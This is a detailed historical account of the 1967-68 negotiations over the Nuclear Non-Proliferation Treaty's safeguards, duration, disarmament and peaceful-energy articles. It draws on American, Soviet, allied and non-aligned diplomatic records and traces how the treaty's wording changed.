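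Fisher gave Roshchin a new draft on 2 November. Under it, non-nuclear states would accept safeguards set out in an agreement with the IAEA, instead of "IAEA safeguards". Britain had suggested similar wording a month earlier, when Washington thought Moscow would never agree to it. West Germany and Japan disliked a sentence on nuclear plants, and the new draft left it out. The draft also referred to the preamble's clause on automated safeguards, as the Germans had asked.

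### An argument about word order

The dispute soon narrowed to the first sentence of the article. The wording went through three main versions:

| Date in 1967 | Proposed by | What each non-nuclear state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Roshchin | IAEA safeguards |
| 2 November | Fisher | Safeguards set out in an agreement with the IAEA, "in accordance with" the Agency's statute and safeguards system |
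| 9 November | Roshchin | Safeguards "in accordance with" the Agency's statute and safeguards system, set out in an agreement with the IAEA |

The last two versions contain almost the same words in a different order. In Fisher's version, the IAEA's rules governed the agreement, which Euratom could negotiate, while in Roshchin's they governed the safeguards themselves. John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, feared that Roshchin's version would require Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood. The British thought the difference was one of presentation and that a comma might settle it.

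Foster defended the American version to the Soviets while privately advising Rusk to accept theirs. He pointed out that the Soviet version was better for Euratom than anything Washington had promised its allies it would seek. Rusk sided with Leddy and appealed directly to Gromyko, who replied on 13 November that the Euratom countries were trying to blackmail the Soviet Union and blamed some "wise men" in Bonn or elsewhere. Five days later Moscow accepted everything in the American draft except the first sentence.

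The Americans then asked their allies to choose between the two November versions and a British alternative. Japan and all the NATO members outside Euratom would accept any of them. West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the American text of 2 November. The Dutch preferred the British text but could accept the American one. Italy had reservations about all three. On 9 December Foster told Roshchin that the American text was the only way forward.

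Because of the deadlock, some State Department officials suggested replacing the article with a general statement in favour of safeguards. Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary, found it incongruous for the two superpowers to hold up the treaty over inspections that neither needed for its own security. ACDA answered that the non-nuclear countries needed them to reassure one another. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless someone inspected Israeli plants.

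Moscow gave way in January 1968 and accepted the American sentence. In return, Fisher made it part of the official American position that any safeguards agreement must enable the IAEA to provide assurance "that no diversion is taking place". Roshchin had wanted him to say that the result could only be IAEA safeguards, but Washington avoided the phrase because West Germany objected to it.

This is the strongest evidence that allies shaped the text. Moscow had resisted the sentence for eleven weeks, and the Americans insisted on it because Bonn and Brussels would accept nothing else. ACDA alone would have settled in the autumn for wording much closer to the Soviet position. Allied governments had influence partly because Leddy and McGhee argued the allies' case inside the American government, against the agency running the negotiation.

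The allies did not get everything they wanted. West Germany seemed to want an arrangement that kept all IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries, and Fisher told Rusk that the United States could not defend that. President Johnson wrote to Kiesinger in December that the IAEA had to be certain that nobody was diverting material to weapons. Belgium asked for a specific assurance about fuel supplies in case the talks between Euratom and the IAEA failed, but did not get one.

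The surviving record may also exaggerate the contrast between the two alliances. It contains dozens of American telegrams about Bonn and Rome, but very little about what Moscow had to promise its own allies. On 2 November, Roshchin told Fisher that he did not know how to explain the new wording to the Soviet allies, who had accepted safeguards on the understanding that there would be a single system. He may have been saying this to bargain, but Foster was telling him much the same about Euratom.

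### Why the nuclear powers were exempt

Exempting the nuclear powers from inspection makes some sense, because inspectors are checking a promise not to make weapons, and the nuclear powers made no such promise. But the allies resented that the exemption also covered those powers' civil nuclear industries. Inspection might burden a West German reactor while an equivalent American or Soviet reactor ran uninspected.

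The main obstacle to equal treatment was the Soviet Union's refusal to accept safeguards. When Rusk appealed to Gromyko in June 1967 to accept them, Gromyko said they were out of the question. He admitted that the treaty was discriminatory but thought that this was in its nature and that everyone should simply acknowledge it. Italy argued that its constitution did not allow treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Canada was willing to reconsider its own objections if Washington and London publicly volunteered for inspection.

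On 2 December Johnson announced that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would accept them on all its nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Brandt called the announcement a significant step towards equality, and Kiesinger wrote Johnson a cordial letter. But the offers were voluntary and were not part of the treaty. They also changed few minds at first, since West Germany and Italy were still holding out in the North Atlantic Council on 6 December. The Soviet Union did not make a comparable arrangement with the IAEA until 1985.

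### How the treaty got a 25-year term

The draft of August 1967 had no time limit. Italy disliked this most, because renouncing nuclear weapons forever would leave it permanently below the nuclear powers. Its ambassador asked for a term of fifteen years, subject to renewal, and its president asked for twenty. On 24 October Italy formally proposed a term of "X years", after which the treaty would renew automatically for every party that had not given notice to leave. West Germany also wanted a time limit.

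The Americans settled on 25 years because they thought Moscow would probably accept nothing shorter. Rusk told the Italians this in August, and two months later members of the Soviet delegation confirmed that anything less was not worth considering. The American delegation in Geneva worked out two possible clauses. Under the first, a conference held after 25 years would decide by majority whether parties could leave. Under the second, each party could decide for itself after the conference's discussion. The delegation warned that Bonn and Rome would not regard the first as a real right to withdraw, so in December Foster proposed the second.

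The Soviets accepted the conference but deleted the individual right to leave. In their version, now in Article X, a majority of the parties decides whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Fisher objected that withdrawal would then depend on other countries' votes or on the ordinary withdrawal clause, which requires extraordinary events. He accepted the Soviet clause as part of the January package but reserved the right to reopen the point, and the clause did not change.

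Italy and West Germany had therefore won a review of the treaty's duration, but not a way out of the treaty. The review conference met in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely, the result Italy had tried to prevent.

### When the allies signed and ratified

Italy signed the treaty on 28 January 1969. West Germany waited until 28 November, a month after Brandt had replaced Kiesinger as chancellor, and Japan until 3 February 1970. The five non-nuclear members of Euratom, including Italy and West Germany, did not ratify until 2 May 1975, when they did so together. Japan followed on 8 June 1976, more than six years after the treaty had come into force.

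The European delay followed the Belgian plan of July 1967. The five signed the treaty but did not ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA had signed an agreement, which they did in April 1973. Under that agreement the IAEA uses Euratom's findings, but its own inspectors also visit plants and take measurements. This is close to the middle course Foster described to Roshchin in December 1967, between duplicating Euratom's work and merely checking its papers. When West Germany ratified the treaty, it declared that nobody should interpret the text in a way that hampered European unification, a position similar to the fourth American answer of 1967.

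Japan had no regional organisation to negotiate for it. When it signed, it said it expected safeguards no less favourable than those other countries received, and in practice it judged its terms against Euratom's.

The conditions allowed the five to put off IAEA inspection until they were satisfied with its terms, and Article III had left enough room for those terms. But the conditions could not hold up the treaty itself. In November 1967 the Germans had asked Washington to delay its own ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed. Washington nevertheless ratified in March 1970, as did Moscow, and the treaty came into force without West Germany, Italy or Japan. Roshchin had called West German membership essential, but West Germany had at least signed the treaty by the time Moscow ratified it.

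### The later dispute over nuclear sharing

The interpretations of 1967 became important again almost fifty years later. At the treaty's review conference on 27 April 2015, Russia accused NATO of breaching both Article I and Article II. Its delegate objected that NATO trained servicemen from non-nuclear countries to use nuclear weapons and included those countries in nuclear planning. Alberque dates the first such charge at a treaty meeting to 2014, when relations between Russia and the West were already deteriorating.

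He replies that the two superpowers had drafted the articles to fit NATO's arrangements. He argues that Moscow gave up its larger aim of weakening the alliance in return for a guarantee that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. He headed an arms control section at NATO when he wrote this, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

The exchange between Foster and Roshchin mostly supports Alberque. Moscow knew in 1967 that the Americans considered joint planning and the deployment of warheads legal, and it went ahead with the treaty. But his account makes the understanding sound firmer than it was. Roshchin refused to say whether the American answers were correct and insisted they would never bind his government. The four answers also don't mention training, which is half of the Russian complaint.

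In 1967 the Indian delegate, V.C. Trivedi, complained that Article I of the draft did not deal with the deployment of nuclear weapons abroad or the training of foreign troops to use them, according to the U.S. Department of State. He wanted the treaty to cover both. Russia has since relied on a similar reading. When President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, he said that the United States had long done the same with its allies and that the move broke no non-proliferation commitments.

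## The case that non-aligned states won a real disarmament obligation

The United States and the Soviet Union mentioned disarmament only in the preamble of their August 1967 draft treaty, where it committed them to very little. Mexico then proposed a duty to negotiate on disarmament, which became Article VI. The American and Soviet co-chairmen removed most of the wording that would have made it easy to hold their countries to that duty, and Sweden later strengthened the article.

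### Disarmament in the preamble

The August preamble called for an end to the nuclear arms race "at the earliest possible date". It also envisaged that states would stop making nuclear weapons, liquidate their stockpiles and remove the weapons from their arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would have eliminated weapons of mass destruction and cut conventional forces as well. Burr (2018) reports in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a summary of the American documents for the National Security Archive, that policymakers in both capitals thought such a treaty virtually impossible to negotiate. Making nuclear disarmament depend on it could therefore delay disarmament for a long time.

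Other governments had been asking for more since the spring. Takeo Miki, Japan's foreign minister, told Foster in May 1967 that the treaty should lead to disarmament, not just freeze the existing position. Foster was willing to insert a statement of intentions and let a review conference look into progress. When Miki raised the subject again on 16 September, Rusk did not want a legal requirement in the treaty and said the absence of China and France made disarmament harder to negotiate.

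ACDA took the same view. On 22 September its acting director, Archibald Alexander, advised Rusk to keep disarmament in the preamble. He wrote that a disarmament article would raise the question of verification and would be "non-negotiable". His paper did not take account of a proposal Mexico had made three days earlier. Within two weeks the State Department was drafting a disarmament article.

### Mexico's "imperfect obligation"

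Jorge Castañeda, the head of the Mexican delegation, presented four amendments on 19 September. Two concerned peaceful nuclear energy and peaceful nuclear explosions, one concerned nuclear-free zones, and one was a new article on disarmament. He called the draft satisfactory on the whole and said that Mexico mainly wanted to turn intentions already in the preamble into legal obligations. His speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967).

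Castañeda argued that the nuclear powers could promise to start negotiations and pursue them in good faith, though they could not promise to conclude agreements with one another. He did not ask them to disarm by a certain date, and said that demanding specific measures in this treaty would be tantamount to opposing it. He admitted that a promise to negotiate would be an "imperfect obligation", because no sanctions would back it, but thought it would still be more than a statement of intention.

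Castañeda's text required each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate agreements "with all speed and perseverance" on banning all nuclear tests, ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons, liquidating stockpiles, and eliminating the weapons and their means of delivery. The preamble had not mentioned tests. Castañeda also listed general and complete disarmament separately, because he thought the preamble made every other measure conditional on it.

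Fisher spoke next, explaining why the United States was about to build a limited defence against ballistic missiles. He said that the system was aimed at a future Chinese threat and made the committee's work more urgent. But a Mexican delegate later told the Americans that her non-aligned colleagues expected the nuclear powers to go on arming without limit while the treaty restricted everyone else. She said they had received the Mexican amendments very favourably, although India and Brazil thought the amendments did not go far enough.

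### Nine days of rewriting

By 28 September the American delegation in Geneva saw that it would probably have to accept an article. It still preferred a stronger preamble, but expected pressure from nearly all the non-aligned members and from America's allies. It warned Washington that many of these governments would treat the response to Mexico as a test of whether the co-chairmen meant to force an unchangeable treaty on them.

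Fisher and Roshchin first discussed the amendments fully on 2 October. According to Burr, Fisher argued for putting the disarmament language in the preamble, and Roshchin argued for putting it in an article. "We will be negotiating here for many years", Roshchin said, so it would do no harm for the treaty to acknowledge this. He also thought the co-chairmen should meet Mexico's wishes even if they had to change the wording, and he offered his own redraft. The Soviet Union therefore deserves some credit for Article VI, though Roshchin supported it because he thought it would do no harm.

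Over the next nine days the two delegations settled most of the wording. They removed "all speed and perseverance" because the Americans feared that other countries would quote it at review conferences and accuse the nuclear powers of failing to meet their obligations. On 5 October the U.S. Department of State suggested telling Mexico that the preamble already conveyed the idea, since it called for an end to the arms race at the earliest possible date. The same cable contained an American redraft that imposed the duty on "each of the Parties" rather than only on the nuclear powers.

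Fisher told the British, Canadian and Italian delegates that the list of measures was dropped because Washington and Moscow would never agree on what to put in it. Washington also could not support abolishing nuclear weapons before general disarmament, because the West relied on them to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. For the same reason, De Palma questioned the phrase "nuclear disarmament". A Soviet delegate, M.V. Antyasov, suggested deleting "nuclear", saying this would bring the text closer to the view of Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, that all parties should have the same disarmament obligation. Four months later, Myrdal asked the co-chairmen to put the word back.

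The longest argument was about verification. The American redraft committed the parties to negotiate "to arrive at further verifiable agreements". Soviet diplomats objected that the word "verifiable" might make non-nuclear governments suspicious, and an important purpose of the article was "to make points" with those governments. They added that the word had no practical importance, since everybody knew the United States would accept nothing it could not verify. On 11 October the U.S. Department of State gave in and offered a new text committing the parties to negotiate "on effective measures". The Soviets responded favorably two days later.

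The new wording removed the reference to verification and also the mention of agreements, which every earlier version had named as the object of the negotiations. It committed the parties only to negotiate *on* measures. The cable of 11 October gives no reason for dropping the mention of agreements. The change may have been a side effect of the dispute over a different word.

Fisher showed the revised amendments to Castañeda over lunch on 24 October. Castañeda had no major disagreement and suggested a few changes, for instance to the article on peaceful energy. A 22 November cable from the U.S. Department of State to NATO capitals gives the disarmament article in the form the co-chairmen tabled in January, once they had settled safeguards.

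### Sweden's two changes

Myrdal replied on 8 February 1968, in a speech printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968). She asked how countries could promise to stay non-nuclear indefinitely if the nuclear powers kept escalating just as indefinitely. She welcomed Article VI but found it considerably weaker than Mexico's proposal. Article VI omitted the proposal's words about speed and perseverance, its undertaking to arrive at agreements, and its mention of a test ban.

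She did not try to get all of this back. She conceded that it would hardly be feasible to oblige states to reach agreements, and that a list might be counterproductive if other measures became possible sooner. Instead she proposed inserting "at an early date" and putting "nuclear" before "disarmament". She also wanted a new preamble paragraph recalling that the parties to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had promised in it to seek an end to all of them.

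Washington decided to accept these amendments within eight days, although in October it had been unwilling to endorse nuclear disarmament by itself. According to *UK Views on Swedish Amendments*, a U.S. Department of State cable of 17 February, Britain wanted to polish the Swedish text, but American officials preferred to leave it alone because their "main objective" in accepting it was "to line up non-aligned support". A full test ban was actually losing support in Washington at the time, according to the department, which told its delegation to be cautious when discussing the prospects for one.

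On 5 March Myrdal told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that she had heard no objections to her amendments. Moscow accepted them on 10 March. Britain got a small last-minute change, so that the measures now "relate to" ending the arms race and "to" nuclear disarmament.

More ambitious proposals failed. Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a nuclear disarmament treaty at the earliest possible date and to put the money saved into a fund for developing countries. Romania wanted them to promise to bring about nuclear disarmament as soon as possible, and Spain wanted an obligation to destroy weapons. Even West Germany asked for more concrete terms. The co-chairmen publicly opposed every attempt to list specific measures. That March, one delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the amendments adopted were "only a fraction" of those proposed.

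### What each change cost

| | Mexico, 19 September 1967 | Co-chairmen, 18 January 1968 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | "Each nuclear-weapon State Party to this Treaty" | "Each of the Parties to this Treaty" | "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" |
| The duty | "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | Same | Same |
| Pace | "with all speed and perseverance" | None | "at an early date", for the arms race |
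| Object | "to arrive at further agreements" | "on effective measures" | "on effective measures" |
| Subjects | Ending tests and manufacture; liquidating stockpiles; eliminating nuclear weapons and their means of delivery | "cessation of the nuclear arms race and disarmament" | "cessation of the nuclear arms race" and "nuclear disarmament" |
| General disarmament | "to reach agreement on a Treaty" | "on a treaty" | "on a treaty" |

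Castañeda had wanted the article to recognise the special responsibility of the nuclear powers. Extending the obligation to all parties obscured that responsibility, because Sweden now owed the same duty as the United States. A nuclear power could answer criticism by saying that others had to do their part too.

Sweden's phrase "at an early date" restored some urgency, but on the most natural reading it applies to ending the arms race, not to nuclear disarmament. The British rewording made the distinction between the two a little clearer.

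The removal of "to arrive at further agreements" was probably the most serious loss. Mexico's text made agreements the purpose of the negotiations, though it did not promise success, and this would have made it harder to go on talking for decades without a result. Without Mexico's list, nobody could later point to a particular item and say that the nuclear powers had neglected it. But Myrdal's argument against a list was reasonable, because one of the first major agreements between the superpowers, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, dealt with a subject that Mexico had not listed.

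Mexico did keep one thing it had asked for. Article VI mentions nuclear disarmament and general disarmament side by side, without requiring one to come before the other. But the preamble still contains the phrase "pursuant to", so a government that wants to link the two can cite it.

### The right to review the treaty

A duty to negotiate was worth more if somebody could regularly ask whether the nuclear powers were carrying it out. According to the U.S. Department of State, Roshchin at first argued for the Soviet Union, in November 1966, that the power to amend the treaty made a review conference unnecessary. Timerbaev then suggested holding the American proposal for a conference in reserve, as a concession to non-nuclear countries. Foster reluctantly agreed to combine the proposal with the Soviet amendment clause, and the drafts of August 1967 and January 1968 provided for a single conference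 after five years.

The two sides still had to settle whether there would be further conferences and whether these could examine the preamble, which contained most of the language on disarmament. In January Roshchin objected that more conferences were unnecessary because non-nuclear states had other places to express their views, but he said he might consider them if the nuclear powers could veto calling one. De Palma said this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The Soviets next suggested requiring a two-thirds majority, which the American delegation also wanted to resist.

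The U.S. Department of State's *Wrap Up on NPT Amendments*, a cable of 28 February that Rusk approved personally, instructed the U.S. delegation to press for regular reviews of the treaty and for those reviews to examine the purposes of the preamble. The department reasoned that regular reviews would make the treaty "most broadly acceptable" and that examining the preamble's purposes would answer critics who thought the obligations unbalanced. The Soviet Union agreed on 10 March. Under Article VIII, a majority of the parties can call a review conference every five years.

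This was only partly a non-aligned success. Japan had first suggested regular reviews, Britain and Italy had argued for including the preamble, and Sweden had proposed letting a majority call further conferences. The Americans had also wanted a commission of nuclear and non-nuclear states to prepare the agenda, but Roshchin would not take up the plan. Still, the nuclear powers now faced regular reviews of their disarmament duty, which they had weakened partly because they feared such reviews.

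### Votes and attention

American and Soviet diplomats told one another frankly that their reason was to get non-nuclear countries to vote for the treaty and then join it. In October 1967 Foster told Rusk that the Mexican amendments were the "fall-back for which we have been preparing", because the treaty needed more balance between the nuclear powers and the rest. He had evidently expected to make a concession, though ACDA's advice that September suggests he had a stronger preamble in mind rather than an article.

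Some of the pressure came from NATO. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a record of a conversation on 4 October, reports that the West German diplomat Berndt von Staden complained about the amendments so far. His government had hoped the non-aligned states would propose changes that it wanted too, including stronger language on disarmament. He thought Bonn would welcome an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate, but that this would not be enough to get West Germany to sign.

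It is hard to say how many votes Article VI won. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) claims that improvements made during the Assembly added at least twenty votes to the number the co-chairmen first expected. But García Robles was reporting on his own negotiations, and he thought the most important improvement concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. He also warned his government that many of the 95 votes in favour came with reservations. Sweden's representative said her vote did not commit her country to sign, and that she hoped for a new pace in disarmament talks in the meantime.

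Four of the eight non-aligned members (Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden) had ratified the treaty by the time it came into force. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, saw no advantage in signing, and the amendments did not change her mind.

*Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers*, a collection drawn mostly from Foreign Office files, notes that the negotiators showed "relatively little attention or concern" for Articles IV and VI compared with nuclear sharing and safeguards. The comparison is fair. The ACDA history devotes nearly seventy pages to the safeguards dispute of September to December 1967 alone, while the co-chairmen agreed on most of Article VI in nine days.

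The finding is less convincing if it means that hardly anyone was interested in the disarmament article. Burr's collection contains more than a dozen American documents on the Mexican amendments from September and October 1967, and Britain itself tried repeatedly to improve the wording in early 1968. The article may have taken little of the negotiators' time because neither superpower expected it to restrict them. A government that argued for eleven weeks over one sentence on safeguards would presumably have argued longer over a disarmament clause it considered a serious constraint.

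### Nuclear-free zones

The co-chairmen readily accepted Article VII. Castañeda proposed taking the sentence on the right to create nuclear-weapon-free zones from the preamble of the August draft and making it an article, almost unchanged. He argued that it belonged in an article because it had legal effect, since it determined what the rest of the treaty permitted. Fisher and Roshchin both found this acceptable, and in February 1968 Mexico's delegate thanked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament for inserting the proposal in full.

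Article VII mattered to Mexico because Mexico had led the negotiation of Latin America's Tlatelolco treaty. But the right to create a nuclear-weapon-free zone is less useful if nuclear powers do not respect the zone, and the article does not require them to. Instead, the nuclear powers agree in a protocol to the Tlatelolco treaty not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.

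In May 1968 Latin American delegates asked the Soviet Union to sign the protocol. On 13 June, the day after the Assembly's vote, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told García Robles and his Colombian and Chilean colleagues that the Soviet Union favoured nuclear-free zones and that he would look into it. García Robles advised his government not to sign the NPT that year unless the Soviet Union signed the protocol. Mexico signed the NPT in July anyway, and the Soviet Union did not sign the protocol until 1978. Other regions have since followed the Latin American example with treaties covering the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia.

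### Article VI after 1968

On 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would soon begin talks on limiting strategic missiles. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks did not start until November 1969. In the United Nations debate that autumn, one delegate accused America's friends of making excuses for the delay.

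In March 1968 Foster had already told President Johnson and the National Security Council that Article VI required negotiations. He mentioned existing American proposals for a test ban and for an end to the production of material for bombs, neither of which was making progress. He also raised a plan to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, which he thought could "take some pressure off" over the test ban.

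The test ban came up repeatedly at the review conferences. Mexico and Romania both brought initiatives to the first, in May 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 3427 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. At the second, in 1980, most participants held that the nuclear powers had not adequately fulfilled Article VI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. *Parties to Non-Proliferation Treaty unable to agree on a final declaration* attributes the failure of the 1990 conference mainly to the test ban.

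| Year | Agreed final document? | Main outcome or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A declaration urging further disarmament efforts |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament and the test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The declaration recorded disagreement over the test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disputes over disarmament, but the parties extended the treaty |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
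| 2005 | No | Among other things, the standing of the commitments made in 2000 |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russian objections to passages on a nuclear plant in Ukraine |

Four of these ten conferences produced an agreed final document. The count excludes the eleventh, scheduled for New York in April and May 2026. Not all of the failures are evidence about Article VI, because the last two had other immediate causes. A conference also cannot compel anyone to act, and its final document requires consensus, so any nuclear power can block criticism of itself.

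The non-nuclear states had the most influence in 1995, when the treaty was due for extension and the nuclear powers wanted it to continue indefinitely. A draft resolution in the conference papers said that extension should lead to further progress on disarmament (United Nations, 1995). Britain said that nuclear disarmament remained its "ultimate goal" (Acronym Institute). The parties extended the treaty without a vote and also adopted disarmament objectives, including a test-ban treaty by 1996. They strengthened the review process so that later conferences would "look forward as well as back" (Acronym Institute).

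Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, in 1996. It has never come into force, partly because the US Senate refused to approve it. By then the non-nuclear states had agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, which gave up their main means of pressure, the threat not to renew it.

The strongest legal support for Article VI came from the International Court of Justice in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges were divided on that question but agreed unanimously that states are obliged to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, which meant that the court read Article VI as requiring states to achieve a result as well as to negotiate.

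The drafting history does not support this reading well. Castañeda had said that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements, Myrdal had agreed with him, and the co-chairmen had removed even the words "to arrive at". But the court also considered later practice when it interpreted the finished text, and a treaty can come to mean more than its drafters intended. Its opinion was advisory, however, and when the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over disarmament, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three countries had broken an obligation.

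Burr notes that by 2018 the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to about 85 per cent below Cold War levels. The end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause than Article VI, since the large reductions began about twenty years after the treaty was signed. A clearer effect of the article is that it gives non-nuclear governments a legal ground for complaint that the August 1967 draft would not have given them. Frustration over the article also helped to produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have refused to join.

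Myrdal had suggested a harsher remedy, withdrawal, in February 1968. She said that if a review showed that the nuclear powers had blatantly disregarded the aim of disarmament, other parties might regard this as an extraordinary event threatening their supreme interests, which is the treaty's test for leaving. North Korea gave other reasons when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

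## Who won the articles on peaceful nuclear energy

Two of Mexico's four amendments of September 1967 dealt with civil nuclear technology, so Articles IV and V are often seen as successes for the non-aligned states. This is largely right for Article V, although that article has never been of much use. But the first paragraph of Article IV comes from a Soviet draft, and the United States had planned to make concessions on the subject later, when the non-aligned states asked for them.

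### A concession held in reserve

Non-nuclear states asked for an article on peaceful nuclear energy. According to the U.S. Department of State, by 22 March 1967 Mexico had proposed one, and an Italian delegate had hinted that American support for it would make his government easier to deal with. On 4 April West Germany's ambassador to NATO also asked for such an article. Industrial countries worried that a ban on weapons would hold back their reactors and fuel plants. Foster told West Germany's science minister in March that the treaty would limit only explosive devices, but the West German government wanted more than his assurance.

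Washington had already told the West Germans that it was willing to strengthen the treaty's language on peaceful uses, but preferred to leave this to "nonaligned initiative at a later stage". The Germans complained that the Americans were leaving other countries to sponsor even the changes that the Americans had accepted. Foster hoped the plan would draw non-nuclear states away from an attack on compulsory inspection. It would presumably also have let those states feel that they had won something.

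The Soviet draft of 20 May added an article declaring that nothing in the treaty affected the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and giving them a right to exchange information. Foster tried to defer the article, but he needed Soviet agreement to the automated-safeguards clause, so he accepted the article in the June package. The version tabled in August is word for word the Soviet text.

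When the Americans gave up their fallback, it was more of a trade than Burr suggests by writing that the Soviets convinced them. Washington had wanted to mention peaceful uses anyway, in a paragraph of the safeguards article. Nonproarchive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2*, a summary of an American paper on the two drafts, lists "inalienable right" and "without discrimination" among the Soviet departures from the American wording. These phrases committed Moscow to little, because the article did not oblige anyone to supply anything.

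The United States sent the August draft to other governments with an explanation, the U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The aide-memoire traced Article IV to "many suggestions by non-nuclear weapon countries" and to the Tlatelolco treaty. This was a reasonably fair account of where the idea came from, but it did not mention that the wording was Soviet.

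The Americans had not used up their concession either. The August article contained only rights, so they could still offer a promise of help.

### From a right to a promise of help

Mexico asked for that promise within four weeks. Its amendment kept the Soviet statement of the right as a first paragraph and added a second, under which parties in a position to help would have "the duty to contribute" to nuclear development, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. The American mission in Geneva telegraphed the second paragraph to the U.S. Department of State.

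The American delegation thought that a "duty" to contribute might create an open-ended obligation, and Roshchin agreed that the word was unacceptable. The delegation suggested "cooperate in contributing" instead. Washington approved this and offered a weaker alternative, under which parties would merely be "encouraged" to contribute. The January 1968 draft used the stronger version, with "shall" in front of it. This was still an obligation, but a vague one, because a government that had agreed to cooperate could decide for itself what to supply, to whom and at what price, whereas one that contributed nothing would plainly have broken a duty to contribute.

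Nigeria's proposals of November 1967 went further than Mexico's. Nigeria wanted each party to report to the IAEA on the help it gave, and the nuclear powers to share the civil by-products of their explosives research. It also wanted the nuclear powers to let foreign scientists work alongside their own experts on nuclear explosive devices, which was an odd request for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The co-chairmen took up none of these proposals. But Burr credits Nigeria with the idea that the nuclear powers should "facilitate" peaceful development, and the verb is in the final text.

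In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material to other countries below the market price, with part of the proceeds going to a United Nations fund for developing countries. The American delegation called this an expensive "bribe" for joining the treaty and a "grandstand play for non-aligned audiences". The Soviets also disliked it but preferred to let someone else block the proposal.

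The industrial allies did better in the safeguards article. Roshchin's compromise of 1 September, which the U.S. Department of State reproduces, required inspection to comply with Article IV and not to hamper economic or technological development. American and Belgian drafts had contained similar protection, and it remains in Article III.

The remaining additions to Article IV date from the General Assembly's debate in spring 1968. The National Security Archive describes American efforts to head off further Mexican amendments as "partly unsuccessful". According to the Wilson Center's summary of a French aide-memoire from that year, Italy and Mexico forced the superpowers to accept the changes on behalf of the non-nuclear delegations. *Draft Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint of the March text, marks each phrase the two governments added on 31 May. The final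 wording below follows the International Peace Institute (2010).

| | August 1967 | Final text | Where the final wording came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right | "inalienable right of all the Parties" | Same | Soviet draft, 20 May 1967 |
| Its limits | "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II" | Same | Soviet draft, 20 May 1967 |
| Exchange | A right to take part | All parties "undertake to facilitate" it and have the right to take part | Nigeria, according to Burr; added 31 May 1968 |
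| What they exchange | "information" | "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" | Information: Mexico, September 1967. Equipment and materials: added 31 May 1968 |
| Help for others | A right "to contribute" | Parties in a position to do so "shall also co-operate in contributing" | Mexico's "duty", softened by the Americans |
| Partners | "other States" | "other States or international organizations" | Mexico, September 1967 |
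| Main beneficiaries | None named | "especially in the territories of non-nuclear-weapon States Party to the Treaty" | Mexico; the co-chairmen limited it to parties |
| Poorer countries | Not mentioned | "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world" | Added 31 May 1968 |

The French aide-memoire calls the concessions of 1968 "more apparent than real" and says that they gave some delegations a pretext for giving in to American and Soviet pressure. France was about to abstain, so it had reason to dismiss them. The mention of equipment and materials was a real gain, because a country needs more than information to build a reactor. But the treaty requires only the "fullest possible" exchange, and suppliers usually decide what is possible.

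The Assembly was bolder in its own resolution. According to the United Nations, it added a preamble paragraph stating that all signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and the equipment to process them. The two powers could accept this more easily there because an Assembly resolution does not bind suppliers as a treaty does.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American programme, called Plowshare. Several developing countries did not want to miss out on what looked like a cheap new kind of civil engineering.

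Articles I and II ban "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. The American aide-memoire of August 1967 explained that the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was "essentially indistinguishable" from that of weapons. A device powerful enough to excavate a harbour could also be used as a weapon. An inspector might check that reactor fuel stayed in the reactor, but no comparable check could ensure that a finished explosive was used only for peaceful purposes. When Japan's foreign minister asked in September 1967 that his country not lose the chance to use peaceful nuclear explosions, Rusk gave him no strong assurance.

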